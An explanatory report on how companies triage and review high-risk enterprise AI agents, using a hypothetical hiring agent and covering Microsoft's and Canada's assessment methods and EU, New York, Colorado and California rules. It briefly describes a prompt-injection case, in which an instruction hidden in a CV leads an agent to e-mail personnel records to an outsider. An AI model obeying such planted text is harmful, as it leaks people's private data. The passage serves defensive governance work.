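# Responsible AI reviews of high-risk enterprise agents: ethics review, bias monitoring and release decisions

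## What is a responsible AI review of an enterprise agent?

A responsible AI review is a company's examination, before release, of how an AI system could affect people. It starts with triage, which determines how much scrutiny the system gets. In an ethics review, reviewers then judge whether the company should use the system, and on what terms, given whom it could harm. Bias tests measure whether the system treats groups of people differently. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, and about 30 per cent of them involved agents, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

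An agent is a system in which an AI model works on a task over several steps, using tools, data and sometimes memory. An enterprise agent is one that an organisation uses in its own work or offers to business customers. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that there is no consensus on how to define "agent".

### The parts of an agent

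Most enterprise agents are built around a large language model. The developer gives the model written instructions, which set out its role and limits, and tools, which are functions it can use to search a database, write to a file or send a message. The model reads the task and outputs a next step, the surrounding software runs any tool that step calls for, and the result goes back to the model. This loop repeats until the model completes the task or a control stops it. Many agents also have a memory that keeps information from earlier steps or sessions available. In IMDA's description, controls (access rights, automatic filters and points at which a person must give approval) surround these parts, along with a log of what the agent did.

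IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, including whether it can change a database or only read it, and whether it can reach systems outside the company. Autonomy is how far the agent can choose its own way to the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. IMDA's scale runs from a person reviewing every action to the agent finishing the task alone, with people at most auditing the results.

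A hypothetical company uses a hiring agent that reads applications, consults personnel records, scores candidates and emails interview invitations. The agent handles 200 applications a month for one type of job. Its action space includes access to two kinds of personal data and the ability to email people outside the company. Its autonomy depends on whether a recruiter must approve each invitation before the agent sends it, which a list of its tools would not show.

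### Why a review of the model is not enough

Before agents, reviewers often assessed a single predictive model with a fixed job. They looked at its training data, inputs, outputs and error rates, and a person usually decided what to do with the score. The *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (Microsoft, 2022), written for Microsoft's own product teams, shows traces of this approach. It required teams to document, for each model, how well the inputs and output represent the concepts behind them, and how far results from the training and test data would generalise. It also called for tests of both the components and the whole system, but had no specific requirements on which tools a system may call or what it may remember.

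Those omissions matter for an agent. Suppose testers find that the hiring agent's model scores applications evenly across groups. That finding does not cover what happens once the agent can open personnel records, where a former employee's sick leave may appear next to the performance notes. If the agent also keeps notes in memory on which candidates recruiters liked, its scores in June may depend on preferences that did not exist when testers examined it in January.

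Ordinary actions can also become risky in combination. If an agent reads CVs, looks up records and sends e-mails, an outsider could hide an instruction in a CV that gets the agent to e-mail them the records. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection. Testing each tool separately could easily miss this risk.

Microsoft now similarly argues that evaluations of individual models and one-off assessments are less effective at catching what arises from interactions within a system. It has added methods for finding agent-specific problems, including misuse of tools, agents that gain more permissions than intended, false information planted in memory, and agents that interfere with each other. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells products for identifying and monitoring agents. But IMDA, which has no such products, also treats an agent's new components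 as new sources of risk.

Model tests are still useful. As IMDA points out, agents inherit their underlying risks from ordinary software and language models, and these risks are familiar: security holes, invented facts, bias and leaked data. Somebody may notice an invented fact in a chatbot's answer, but an agent that includes one in its plan can act on it. A biased score also does more damage when it automatically determines who is invited, in this case for about 2,400 applications a year.

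### Four reviews, four questions

A responsible AI review is usually one of several reviews that an agent must pass. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's IT organisation handles agents for internal use. Custom agents need security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI reviews before they enter the company-wide catalogue, while simple agents that only retrieve documents skip them.

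| Review | Its question | Asked of the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How could someone attack or misuse the agent, and do its defences suffice? | Could text hidden in a CV make it send personnel records to an outsider? |
| Privacy | May the agent collect, use and keep this personal data? | Does scoring an applicant justify opening personnel records? |
| Accessibility | Can people with disabilities use it? | Can an applicant with a screen reader respond to the invitation? |
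| Responsible AI | Whom could the agent harm, even if nobody attacks it, and on what terms should the company use it? | Do women and men with equal qualifications get invitations at equal rates? |

An agent can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a hiring agent may have excellent defences and a lawful basis for every record it opens, yet still pass over older applicants. Local institutions can also add their own review. European works councils, which represent employees, had to examine Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent because it can reach sensitive personal information. That agent answers questions about IT, human resources and facilities.

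The four reviews are less separate in practice than in a table. "Privacy and security" is one of Microsoft's six AI principles, so in the broad sense all four belong to responsible AI. Yet the Microsoft Standard of 2022 gives privacy, security and accessibility one line each and refers teams to separate company policies for the details. The overlap has since grown. When Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends e-mails and manages calendars for office workers, its responsible AI reviewers worked with the company's attack-testing team. They identified prompt injection as one of the main risks, as a security reviewer would have too.

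### Developer and deployer

The developer builds the agent and the deployer uses it. One company can be both. The distinction matters to a review because the two know different things. A vendor that sells a hiring agent knows how it tested the agent and which safeguards it built in, but not who applies for jobs at the customer's firm, what the personnel records contain or whether recruiters read the scores carefully. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the general problem that those in charge of one part of the process often cannot see or control the others.

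So a company that buys its hiring agent can neither simply adopt the vendor's review nor redo it from scratch. The latest version of the Microsoft Standard is the first to include a chapter for deployers, which deals with this problem. A team starts from the developer's documentation of intended uses and limitations and checks whether the application falls into a category that needs special review or that the company prohibits. It then assesses the risks of the actual use, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The team records its reasons for proceeding and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone must accept for the release to go ahead. After launch, it monitors the application and, where appropriate, reports problems to the developer.

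Microsoft's deployer chapter covers only applications from other companies. An agent that Microsoft builds for its own staff comes under the developer chapter, even though Microsoft is also its deployer in the ordinary sense.

### From principles to procedures

Companies had AI principles before they had any of these procedures. Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. An engineer can do little with such a list until someone specifies what to test. Microsoft launched the first version of its Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019 and published a second in June 2022.

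*Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) describes a March 2020 academic study that found speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more data, and later wrote this approach into the fairness rules of its Standard.

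The 2022 version divides the six principles into 17 goals and most of the goals into numbered requirements. One goal applies to the hiring agent because it covers systems that affect who gets opportunities in employment and other fields. Under it, Microsoft teams must identify the groups at risk and write down the largest difference they will accept between the rates at which groups receive the opportunity. They test the system against that target, try to reduce the differences, and document any that remain, along with any factors that justify them. Each team chooses its own target because the Standard doesn't specify one, so much depends on the judgment of the people who review that choice.

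Microsoft then extended these rules, adding requirements for generative AI in 2023 and, over the next two years, guidance on persistent memory, agents that operate a computer, and increasingly autonomous agents. In 2025–26 it rebuilt the Standard. The new version distinguishes between models, the platform services on which developers build, and finished applications, and it has separate chapters for developing and deploying. Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements are added in particular cases, such as agentic AI or the most capable models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) presents the scenario requirements as the part that can change as capabilities and risks change. Agents have no layer of their own because agentic features can appear in a model, a platform or an application. An application like the hiring agent would therefore have to meet both the core requirements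 for applications and the scenario requirements for agentic AI.

Microsoft arranges its risk work under four functions from NIST's framework, which is voluntary and which many kinds of organisation can use. NIST calls them govern, map, measure and manage:

- To govern is to set policies, roles and a tolerance for risk, with executives taking responsibility for the decisions.
- To map is to establish what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect, so that the organisation can make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
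- To measure is to test for the risks that mapping brought up, both before deployment and regularly during operation.
- To manage is to act on the results, by reducing risks to an acceptable level and responding when something goes wrong.

For the hiring agent, mapping might reveal that rejected applicants never learn an agent scored them. Measuring would include comparing invitation rates. Managing might mean removing the agent's access to personnel records, and governing would include naming the executive accountable for the outcome. NIST stresses that the functions are neither a checklist nor a fixed sequence, and that governing is part of the other three. Microsoft adds a separate release step, in which central reviewers check that teams have dealt with the risks.

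NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It says on the framework's web page that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text has a category on workforce diversity, which looks unlikely to remain in its present form. A separate entry calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, but it uses none of the listed terms, so the instruction does not clearly apply to it.

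### From intake to monitoring

How the steps follow one another differs from company to company. In Microsoft's IT organisation, as Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes it, a team registers a new system in an internal portal during the design phase, and its answers on the form determine which requirements apply. Before launch the team documents the data, the possible harms and the safeguards in a release assessment. Experts in responsible AI, security, privacy and other fields examine the systems that use generative AI or have a sensitive purpose. Spelled out in full, the sequence for the hiring agent would run like this:

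1. At intake, the team registers the agent's purpose, owner, tools, data and intended users.
2. In triage, reviewers decide from those facts whether it is a high-risk agent, meaning one whose use or powers call for a full review (some laws define the category in their own way).
3. The team writes an impact assessment, a record of the agent's purpose, the people it affects, the possible harms and the safeguards, preferably before development starts.
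4. In the ethics review, reviewers use that record to judge whether the company should use the agent and on what terms.
5. Testers check the agent for bias by comparing outcomes between groups that differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.
6. Specialists carry out the security, privacy and accessibility reviews alongside this work and share findings that bear on it.
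7. At the release gate, a point that the agent may pass only if it meets stated conditions, someone with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk or refuses it.
8. After release, the company keeps measuring whether the agent treats groups differently, which is called bias monitoring, and sends the agent back for review when its model, tools or use changes.

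## How does a company decide which agents need a full review?

Employees who cannot program can now build their own AI agents, so a large company may have far more agents than its reviewers can examine. Microsoft has published two triage methods. Its IT organisation sorts the company's internal agents mainly by what they can access and which actions they can take, while its Sensitive Uses programme sorts AI systems by how they could affect people. The Canadian government uses a questionnaire that produces a risk score.

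### Sorting by tool, reach and power to act

Microsoft's IT organisation considers which tool an employee used to build the agent, how widely the agent will circulate, which data sources it draws on, and whether it can do more than read. The building tool settles much of the rest, since each tool limits the data and actions available to its agents. The matrix that Microsoft has published looks like this in outline:

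| Building tool | What its agents can do | Who can use them | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint agent builder | Answer questions from documents stored on a SharePoint site | People with a link, or users of the site | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from documents, websites and other internal sources | The creator, or people with a link | None |
| Copilot Studio | Look things up, or read and write data in other systems | Up to ten people, or the whole company through its catalogue | Full set before an agent enters the catalogue |
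| Microsoft Foundry | Call other software and automate workflows | Users of a Teams app, or the whole company through its catalogue | Full set before publication |

The full set of reviews consists of the usual four, from security to responsible AI, plus a check specific to the environment where the team built the agent.

Microsoft exempts simple agents because they can only find and present information, and their access depends on what their creator is allowed to see. If the permissions on the underlying documents are set correctly, these agents should not expose anything new. The IT organisation doesn't check them in advance, but it takes them down on request.

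The hiring agent opens personnel records and sends emails, so a team would have to build it with one of the more powerful tools, and it would need every review before it could enter the company catalogue. But the matrix also lets teams share a custom agent with up to ten people, and it requires the reviews for wider publication. A recruiting team of eight could apparently use the hiring agent without them. Reach here means the number of employees who use an agent, so it excludes the people who submit the 200 applications the hiring agent scores each month.

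### Sorting by effect on people

The Sensitive Uses programme, which Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI runs, starts from the people a system could affect. Teams must notify the office if the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could do any of the following:

- Have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities. Microsoft's example is a system that prioritises access to healthcare.
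- Cause significant physical or psychological injury, a risk with safety alert systems in industrial workplaces.
- Restrict or undermine people's human rights, as image recognition in public spaces could do to the right of assembly.

An agent needs a full review if it meets any one of the triggers. The hiring agent meets the first, however many recruiters use it, because a job is a life opportunity.

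Microsoft also has a category of restricted uses, which its Office of Responsible AI defines and periodically updates. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, describes these uses as subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. The company's newer rules for deploying other companies' applications prohibit any deployment in a restricted category, so triage can end in a refusal before a full review begins.

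Most product teams are not experts in these categories, so Microsoft asks them a few factual questions to determine which requirements apply to a product. Teams can answer "Does the system rank job applicants?" more consistently than "Is the system high-risk?", which would require them to judge the risk of their own product. In 2025–26 Microsoft revised the rules that turn answers into risk levels and added quality checks on the results.

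Microsoft says its Sensitive Uses programme received more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Over 30 per cent of the cases concerned agents or related kinds of autonomy, including agents that operate a computer. Nearly 30 per cent involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

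Microsoft's report gives inconsistent figures for agents. Its summary page applies the 30 per cent to the nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews of the same period, which would mean about 750 agentic products. The detailed section applies it to the Sensitive Use cases, which would mean at least 135. The detailed section is more plausible because it breaks down the cases and matches another passage in the report. The share of agents among all the generative AI reviews is therefore uncertain.

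### Why a company needs both

Suppose a recruiter uses the SharePoint tool to build an agent that reads the CVs in a folder, compares the candidates and suggests a shortlist. This agent cannot send an email or change a file, so it needs no review under the IT organisation's matrix. Yet if the recruiter invites only the people on the shortlist, the agent affects applicants nearly as much as the full hiring agent does. The Sensitive Uses triggers cover this agent, provided somebody reports it.

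An agent that updates and deletes records in an equipment database has little effect on anyone's rights or career, but an attacker or a planning error could make it do expensive damage. A company might miss that risk if it triages agents only by whether they could affect people's life opportunities or human rights, or cause injury.

The simplest way to combine power to act and effect on people is to send an agent to full review if it ranks high on either. Averaging them would be a mistake because the shortlist agent's modest permissions would offset its effect on applicants. Microsoft already combines the two to some extent. Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work, qualified for a Sensitive Use review because of its agentic capabilities, although none of the three triggers mentions them.

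### Scoring the hiring agent with Canada's method

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for systems that make or support administrative decisions. Companies can use it too, because its software is open source.

The version of May 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The result is the number of risk points as a percentage of 169. If a team earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, which takes 62 of the 77, the tool first deducts 15 per cent from the risk points. The percentage then gives one of four levels:

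- Level I, little to no impact: 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II, moderate impact: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III, high impact: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV, very high impact: 76 to 100 per cent

Departments have to do more at higher levels, for example in peer review and in how far people take part in the decisions.

The wording of the questions comes from a revision in spring 2025, which *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out. Applied to the hiring agent, the six risk areas look like this:

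| Risk area | Maximum points | What would count for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | Hiring can attract public scrutiny and lawsuits, and outsiders could try to exploit the agent |
| System | 17 | Who built and configured it, and whether recruiters could manage without it |
| Algorithm | 15 | A language model's scores are hard to explain, and the agent's memory may change them |
| Decision | 8 | The decision concerns employment |
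| Impact | 52 | The agent exercises judgment, scores every applicant and could wrongly pass someone over |
| Data | 55 | It uses personal information from two sources and connects to other IT systems |

The Secretariat's page lists the maximum points for each area but not the points for each answer, so a score worked out by hand is an estimate. Suppose the hiring agent gets half the points for impact and data, where most of its risks lie, and a quarter of the points in the other four areas. Its score would be 53.5 plus 15.5, or 69 out of a possible 169 points. That is 41 per cent, which puts the agent at Level II. With the deduction for good safeguards, the score would fall to about 59 points, or 35 per cent, which is still Level II.

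With the other four areas unchanged, any share of the impact and data points from about 27 to 64 per cent, not just one half, leads to Level II before the deduction.

A company that reserved full reviews for Level III and above, which Canada calls high and very high impact, would therefore probably exempt the hiring agent, but Microsoft's first trigger would catch it. The methods disagree because Canada's adds up points, so low scores on matters such as environmental harm keep the total down even when the effect on someone's career is serious. A score is still useful for deciding which of several hundred cases to examine first. But a company that uses one should either start full reviews at Level II or make employment decisions an automatic trigger, especially because some laws classify hiring systems as high-risk regardless of the company's score.

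### When teams assess themselves

These methods depend on answers from people who usually want the system released. A published Canadian case shows how much a few of those answers can affect the result. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which maintains the scoring tool, had to complete it for its own pilot of Knockri, commercial software that transcribes job candidates' recorded interview answers and scores them for signs of particular behaviour.

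In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot, the team answered that the hiring decision would have little to no impact on candidates' economic interests. It explained that these interests depend mainly on the labour market and that the number of openings stays the same. That may be true of candidates as a group, but not of the person who misses out on the job. The team also answered that the system used no personal information as input, although the same form describes the input as audio recordings of candidates and counts the recordings as personal information.

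The pilot received 33 risk points and 37 safeguard points under an older version of the tool. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximums as 126 and 46. The pilot's risk score was therefore 26 per cent of the maximum, just inside Level II. But its safeguard score was just above the 36.8 points needed for the deduction, which lowered its risk score to 28, or 22 per cent, and moved it to Level I.

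One of those 37 points was for a privacy impact assessment that the team had not finished. The form describes what the assessment "will focus on" and gives April 2024 as its estimated completion date. Without that point, the pilot would have been at Level II.

At Level I, the form required no peer review, no notice to candidates and no special approval to operate, and it allowed decisions without direct human involvement. The team planned stronger protections, including a human resources adviser's review of every candidate and the option of an in-person assessment instead. Still, the result is odd next to PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, in which a prototype assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Canada's public services and procurement department was rated Level II under the same version of the tool.

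The weights partly explain the Knockri result. The form gave one point for a decision about employment and four for a connection to other IT systems.

The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the team in charge of the tool calls it a work in progress. The 2025 revision tightened several questions. Teams now have to state what impact a decision could have, rather than what impact it would likely have, and consider people whom the system wrongly overlooks. One remaining problem is the instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when a team does not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the team gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but it lets a team lower its score on questions about risk by not finding out the answer.

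Canada guards against poor answers mainly by requiring departments to publish their results, so outsiders can check the arithmetic of the Knockri pilot. The Secretariat also recommends that people with different expertise complete the form together, and tells them to be ready to supply evidence. A company's triage form normally stays inside the company, so someone outside the product team has to check it. Microsoft's new quality checks serve this purpose, but its report gives no figure for how often they change a product's risk level.

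### When the use changes

Accurate answers can also go out of date. Recruiters might use an agent to summarise CVs and, a few weeks later, start asking it for the five best candidates. The agent now influences who gets an interview, but a matrix based on its tools, permissions and data would give the same result as before because none of those has changed.

Canada requires departments to review and update their assessments on a schedule and when a system's functionality or scope changes. The schedule matters because a team may not recognise a gradual change in use as a change of scope. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or fall into Level III or IV.

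Microsoft asks teams to write down unsupported uses, meaning foreseeable uses for which they did not design or evaluate the system. Reviewers can later compare the list with actual use, but it won't stop a recruiter who never reads it. A limit built into the product is stronger. Copilot Cowork, for example, refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. A CV summariser could also refuse to rank candidates until the company had reviewed that use, although users might get around the refusal by rewording the request.

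### Finding agents that nobody reported

Reviewers can't triage an agent they don't know about. The usual remedy is an inventory. Microsoft's IT organisation registers professionally developed agents in the system it already uses to catalogue software, and expects them to comply with its policies within 14 days. It also collects data on what agents do, which can reveal later violations. In its experience, agents tend to fall out of compliance when the company introduces new policies, metrics or deadlines.

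Ownership rules remove some of the agents that nobody looks after. In an earlier account of the matrix, Microsoft said it deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves. Teams must periodically confirm that they still need their agents and take responsibility for them. This limits what Microsoft calls agent sprawl, the build-up of duplicate and abandoned agents. But an agent with an active, satisfied owner can pass every check and still treat applicants unfairly.

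A company can find unreviewed agents by comparing its inventory with its list of completed reviews, but most of the agents it finds won't have needed a review. The recruiter's shortlist agent would be hard to spot among them, because its entry might show a named owner, a simple building tool and access to one SharePoint folder. Microsoft plans to filter its inventory by features such as the type of agent and how it was built, which would not single out the shortlist agent either. Searching by data source would work better. If an agent can read job applications or personnel records, someone should ask its owner what people use it for.

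Even a good inventory may miss agents that employees run through outside services or personal accounts. Take-downs are a weak safeguard for these and for the exempt agents, because someone has to notice a problem and complain. An employee can report a confidential file that appears in an agent's answer, but a rejected applicant probably doesn't know that the agent exists.

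## What does the law require for high-risk agents?

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants as high-risk, but the duties that follow from this classification will not apply until December 2027. Until then, the most important laws for a hiring agent are often the older bans on employment discrimination, which apply whether a recruiter or a program does the sorting. Newer rules on AI add to these bans in some places:

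| Rules | Whom they bind | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and deployers of AI for listed uses, including hiring | Apply to hiring from 2 December 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies filling jobs in the city | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about people | Due on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
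| California, civil rights rules | Employers and those who act for them | In force since October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Businesses above certain size thresholds | Risk assessments for new uses since January 2026; notices and opt-outs from January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | In force |
| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published in January 2026 |

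### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act calls the developer of a system its provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU, because it covers systems whose output people use in the EU. An American company would have to comply if its agent screened applicants for a job in Dublin.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls into one of eight areas in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The employment entry covers analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Annex III classifies systems by intended use, so an agent's tools, memory and autonomy do not determine whether it is listed.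 The agent that deletes records in an equipment database is therefore not high-risk under the Act.

Article 6(3) exempts systems in these areas that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of four kinds of work: a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already done, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work.

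Scoring candidates is profiling, so the hiring agent is high-risk even if its developer describes the scores as preparation for a recruiter's decision. The SharePoint agent that suggests a shortlist is high-risk for the same reason. An agent that only copied dates and job titles from CVs into a standard form would probably be exempt. A CV summariser is harder to classify, because condensing a CV may be preparatory work, but describing someone as a strong candidate is evaluation.

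Many enterprise agents have no single intended purpose. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on such systems in May 2026. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system will count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a vendor that advertises an office agent with a video of it ranking CVs could not avoid the high-risk classification just by forbidding its use for hiring in the terms of service.

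If the vendor does exclude hiring and a customer uses the agent for it anyway, the customer can legally become the provider. A recruiter who turns a general assistant into a shortlisting tool could leave their employer with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must normally help by supplying technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. But under the 2026 amendments, it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The customer may then have to document a system it did not build, with little help from the vendor.

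### What providers and deployers must do

The main duties for a hiring agent look like this:

| | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Set up risk management, examine the data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, assess conformity with the Act, register the system | Keep the risk management going, monitor performance, report serious incidents |
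| Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the agent, inform affected staff and their representatives | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants about it, explain its role in a decision on request |

The conformity assessment resembles a release gate because the provider may not release the system without it. For hiring systems, however, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. This creates the same self-assessment problem as in triage, although regulators can demand the documentation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

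A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The hiring agent's developer would probably meet this definition by giving the agent a new tool for searching applicants' social media accounts. A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider.

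For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The developer of the hiring agent could therefore state in advance that the agent will remember which candidates recruiters liked. Its scores might then shift a long way within the documented plan without triggering a new assessment. It is also unclear whether notes in an agent's memory count as learning, since the underlying model stays the same.

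None of this applies yet. The EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed the rules on classification, requirements and duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market at the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a company that releases its hiring agent in 2026 might stay outside them for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also extended the legal basis for processing sensitive data in bias checks.

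The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. It usually requires an employer to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using software to evaluate applicants on a large scale, and to review the assessment when the risk changes.

### Does the rights assessment suit agents?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must then notify the national regulator of the results.

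The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town council must therefore do the assessment for a hiring agent that an ordinary private company could use without one.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the assessment suits agents poorly because it is done once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change regularly. They do not think deployers' other duties make up for this. The rules on human oversight are general, monitoring depends largely on the provider's instructions, and the logging requirement does not focus on fairness. Deployers must also ensure that input data is sufficiently representative, but Gardhouse and colleagues interpret this as a check at deployment rather than a continuing one.

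Suppose that, some months after the council's assessment, the agent's notes on recruiters' choices lead it to favour applicants without career breaks. Article 27 requires the council to update its assessment when any of the listed information is out of date, and a new risk to people returning from parental leave would make that information out of date. The assessment is therefore less static than the criticism suggests. But the council has to notice the change first, and Article 27 does not require it to compare outcomes between groups. If the council had instead connected the agent to a new database, it would have known about the change and could have updated the assessment immediately, so the criticism is stronger for gradual drift than for changes that deployers make themselves.

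Some of the provider's duties reduce this problem. Under Article 15, the provider of a system that keeps learning must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is close to what happens in the council's case. The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life. If the provider's instructions tell deployers to compare invitation rates every month, deployers must do so as part of their legal duty to monitor. But providers have little commercial reason to write such demanding instructions, so Gardhouse and colleagues are right to regard this as a weak point.

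For private employers, the narrow scope of Article 27 matters more than the timing. The paper also criticises the scope, and lists employment management among the uses that do not trigger the duty to assess rights impacts. It overstates this by saying that Article 27 primarily covers credit and insurance, because public bodies must assess nearly all Annex III uses. Still, most hiring agents will belong to private companies, which do not have to carry out a rights assessment for them or keep one up to date.

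### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare the tool's selection rates across sexes and across racial or ethnic groups. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. No result makes the tool illegal under this law, even a ratio below four-fifths, which US regulators treat as a warning sign. A ratio that low could still help an applicant who sues for discrimination.

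The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If the hiring agent sends invitations without approval, the company needs an audit. If recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, the company can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and candidates and regulators can hardly check that conclusion from outside.

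For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the problem that a missing report could mean either compliance or a violation. Some employers may not use such tools, or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition.

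The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, yet when auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department.

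Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A company that used an unaudited agent for a year could in theory owe more than half a million dollars, but the prospect is unlikely to worry it much if the city rarely looks for violations.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first US law to impose broad duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, then replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law, SB 26-189, drops both requirements. The new law keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and records. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January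 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions, including those about employment. PPC Land (2026) quotes the bill's broad definition, which includes rankings and scores used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The company would have to give clear notice that it uses the hiring agent. It would also have to send the applicant a plain description of the agent's role within 30 days of a rejection the agent influenced. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the company must tell the applicant how to request more information, correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

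These duties could reveal individual errors, such as a wrong date in a personnel record. They are less likely to reveal that the agent invites older applicants at a lower rate, because one applicant cannot see how it treated the others. The duties the legislature removed were better suited to detecting such a pattern. The company still needs to prepare before release, because it cannot explain the agent's role in a rejection without a record of it.

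The details were still undecided in the autumn. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, proposed rules in August on what to tell rejected applicants, who is qualified to conduct the human review and which records to keep. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports that regulators also asked the public which of two tests to use for deciding whether a tool falls within the rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set the public hearing for 26 October, about two months before the law was due to start.

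California has two sets of rules. The first, from its Civil Rights Council, applies the state's existing discrimination law to automated decisions in employment. These rules do not require employers to test their tools, but testing becomes relevant if somebody sues, including how recent and thorough it was and what the employer did about the results. If the company ran a bias test on its hiring agent and then ignored the results, the test could count against the company. The rules also require employers to keep related records for four years.

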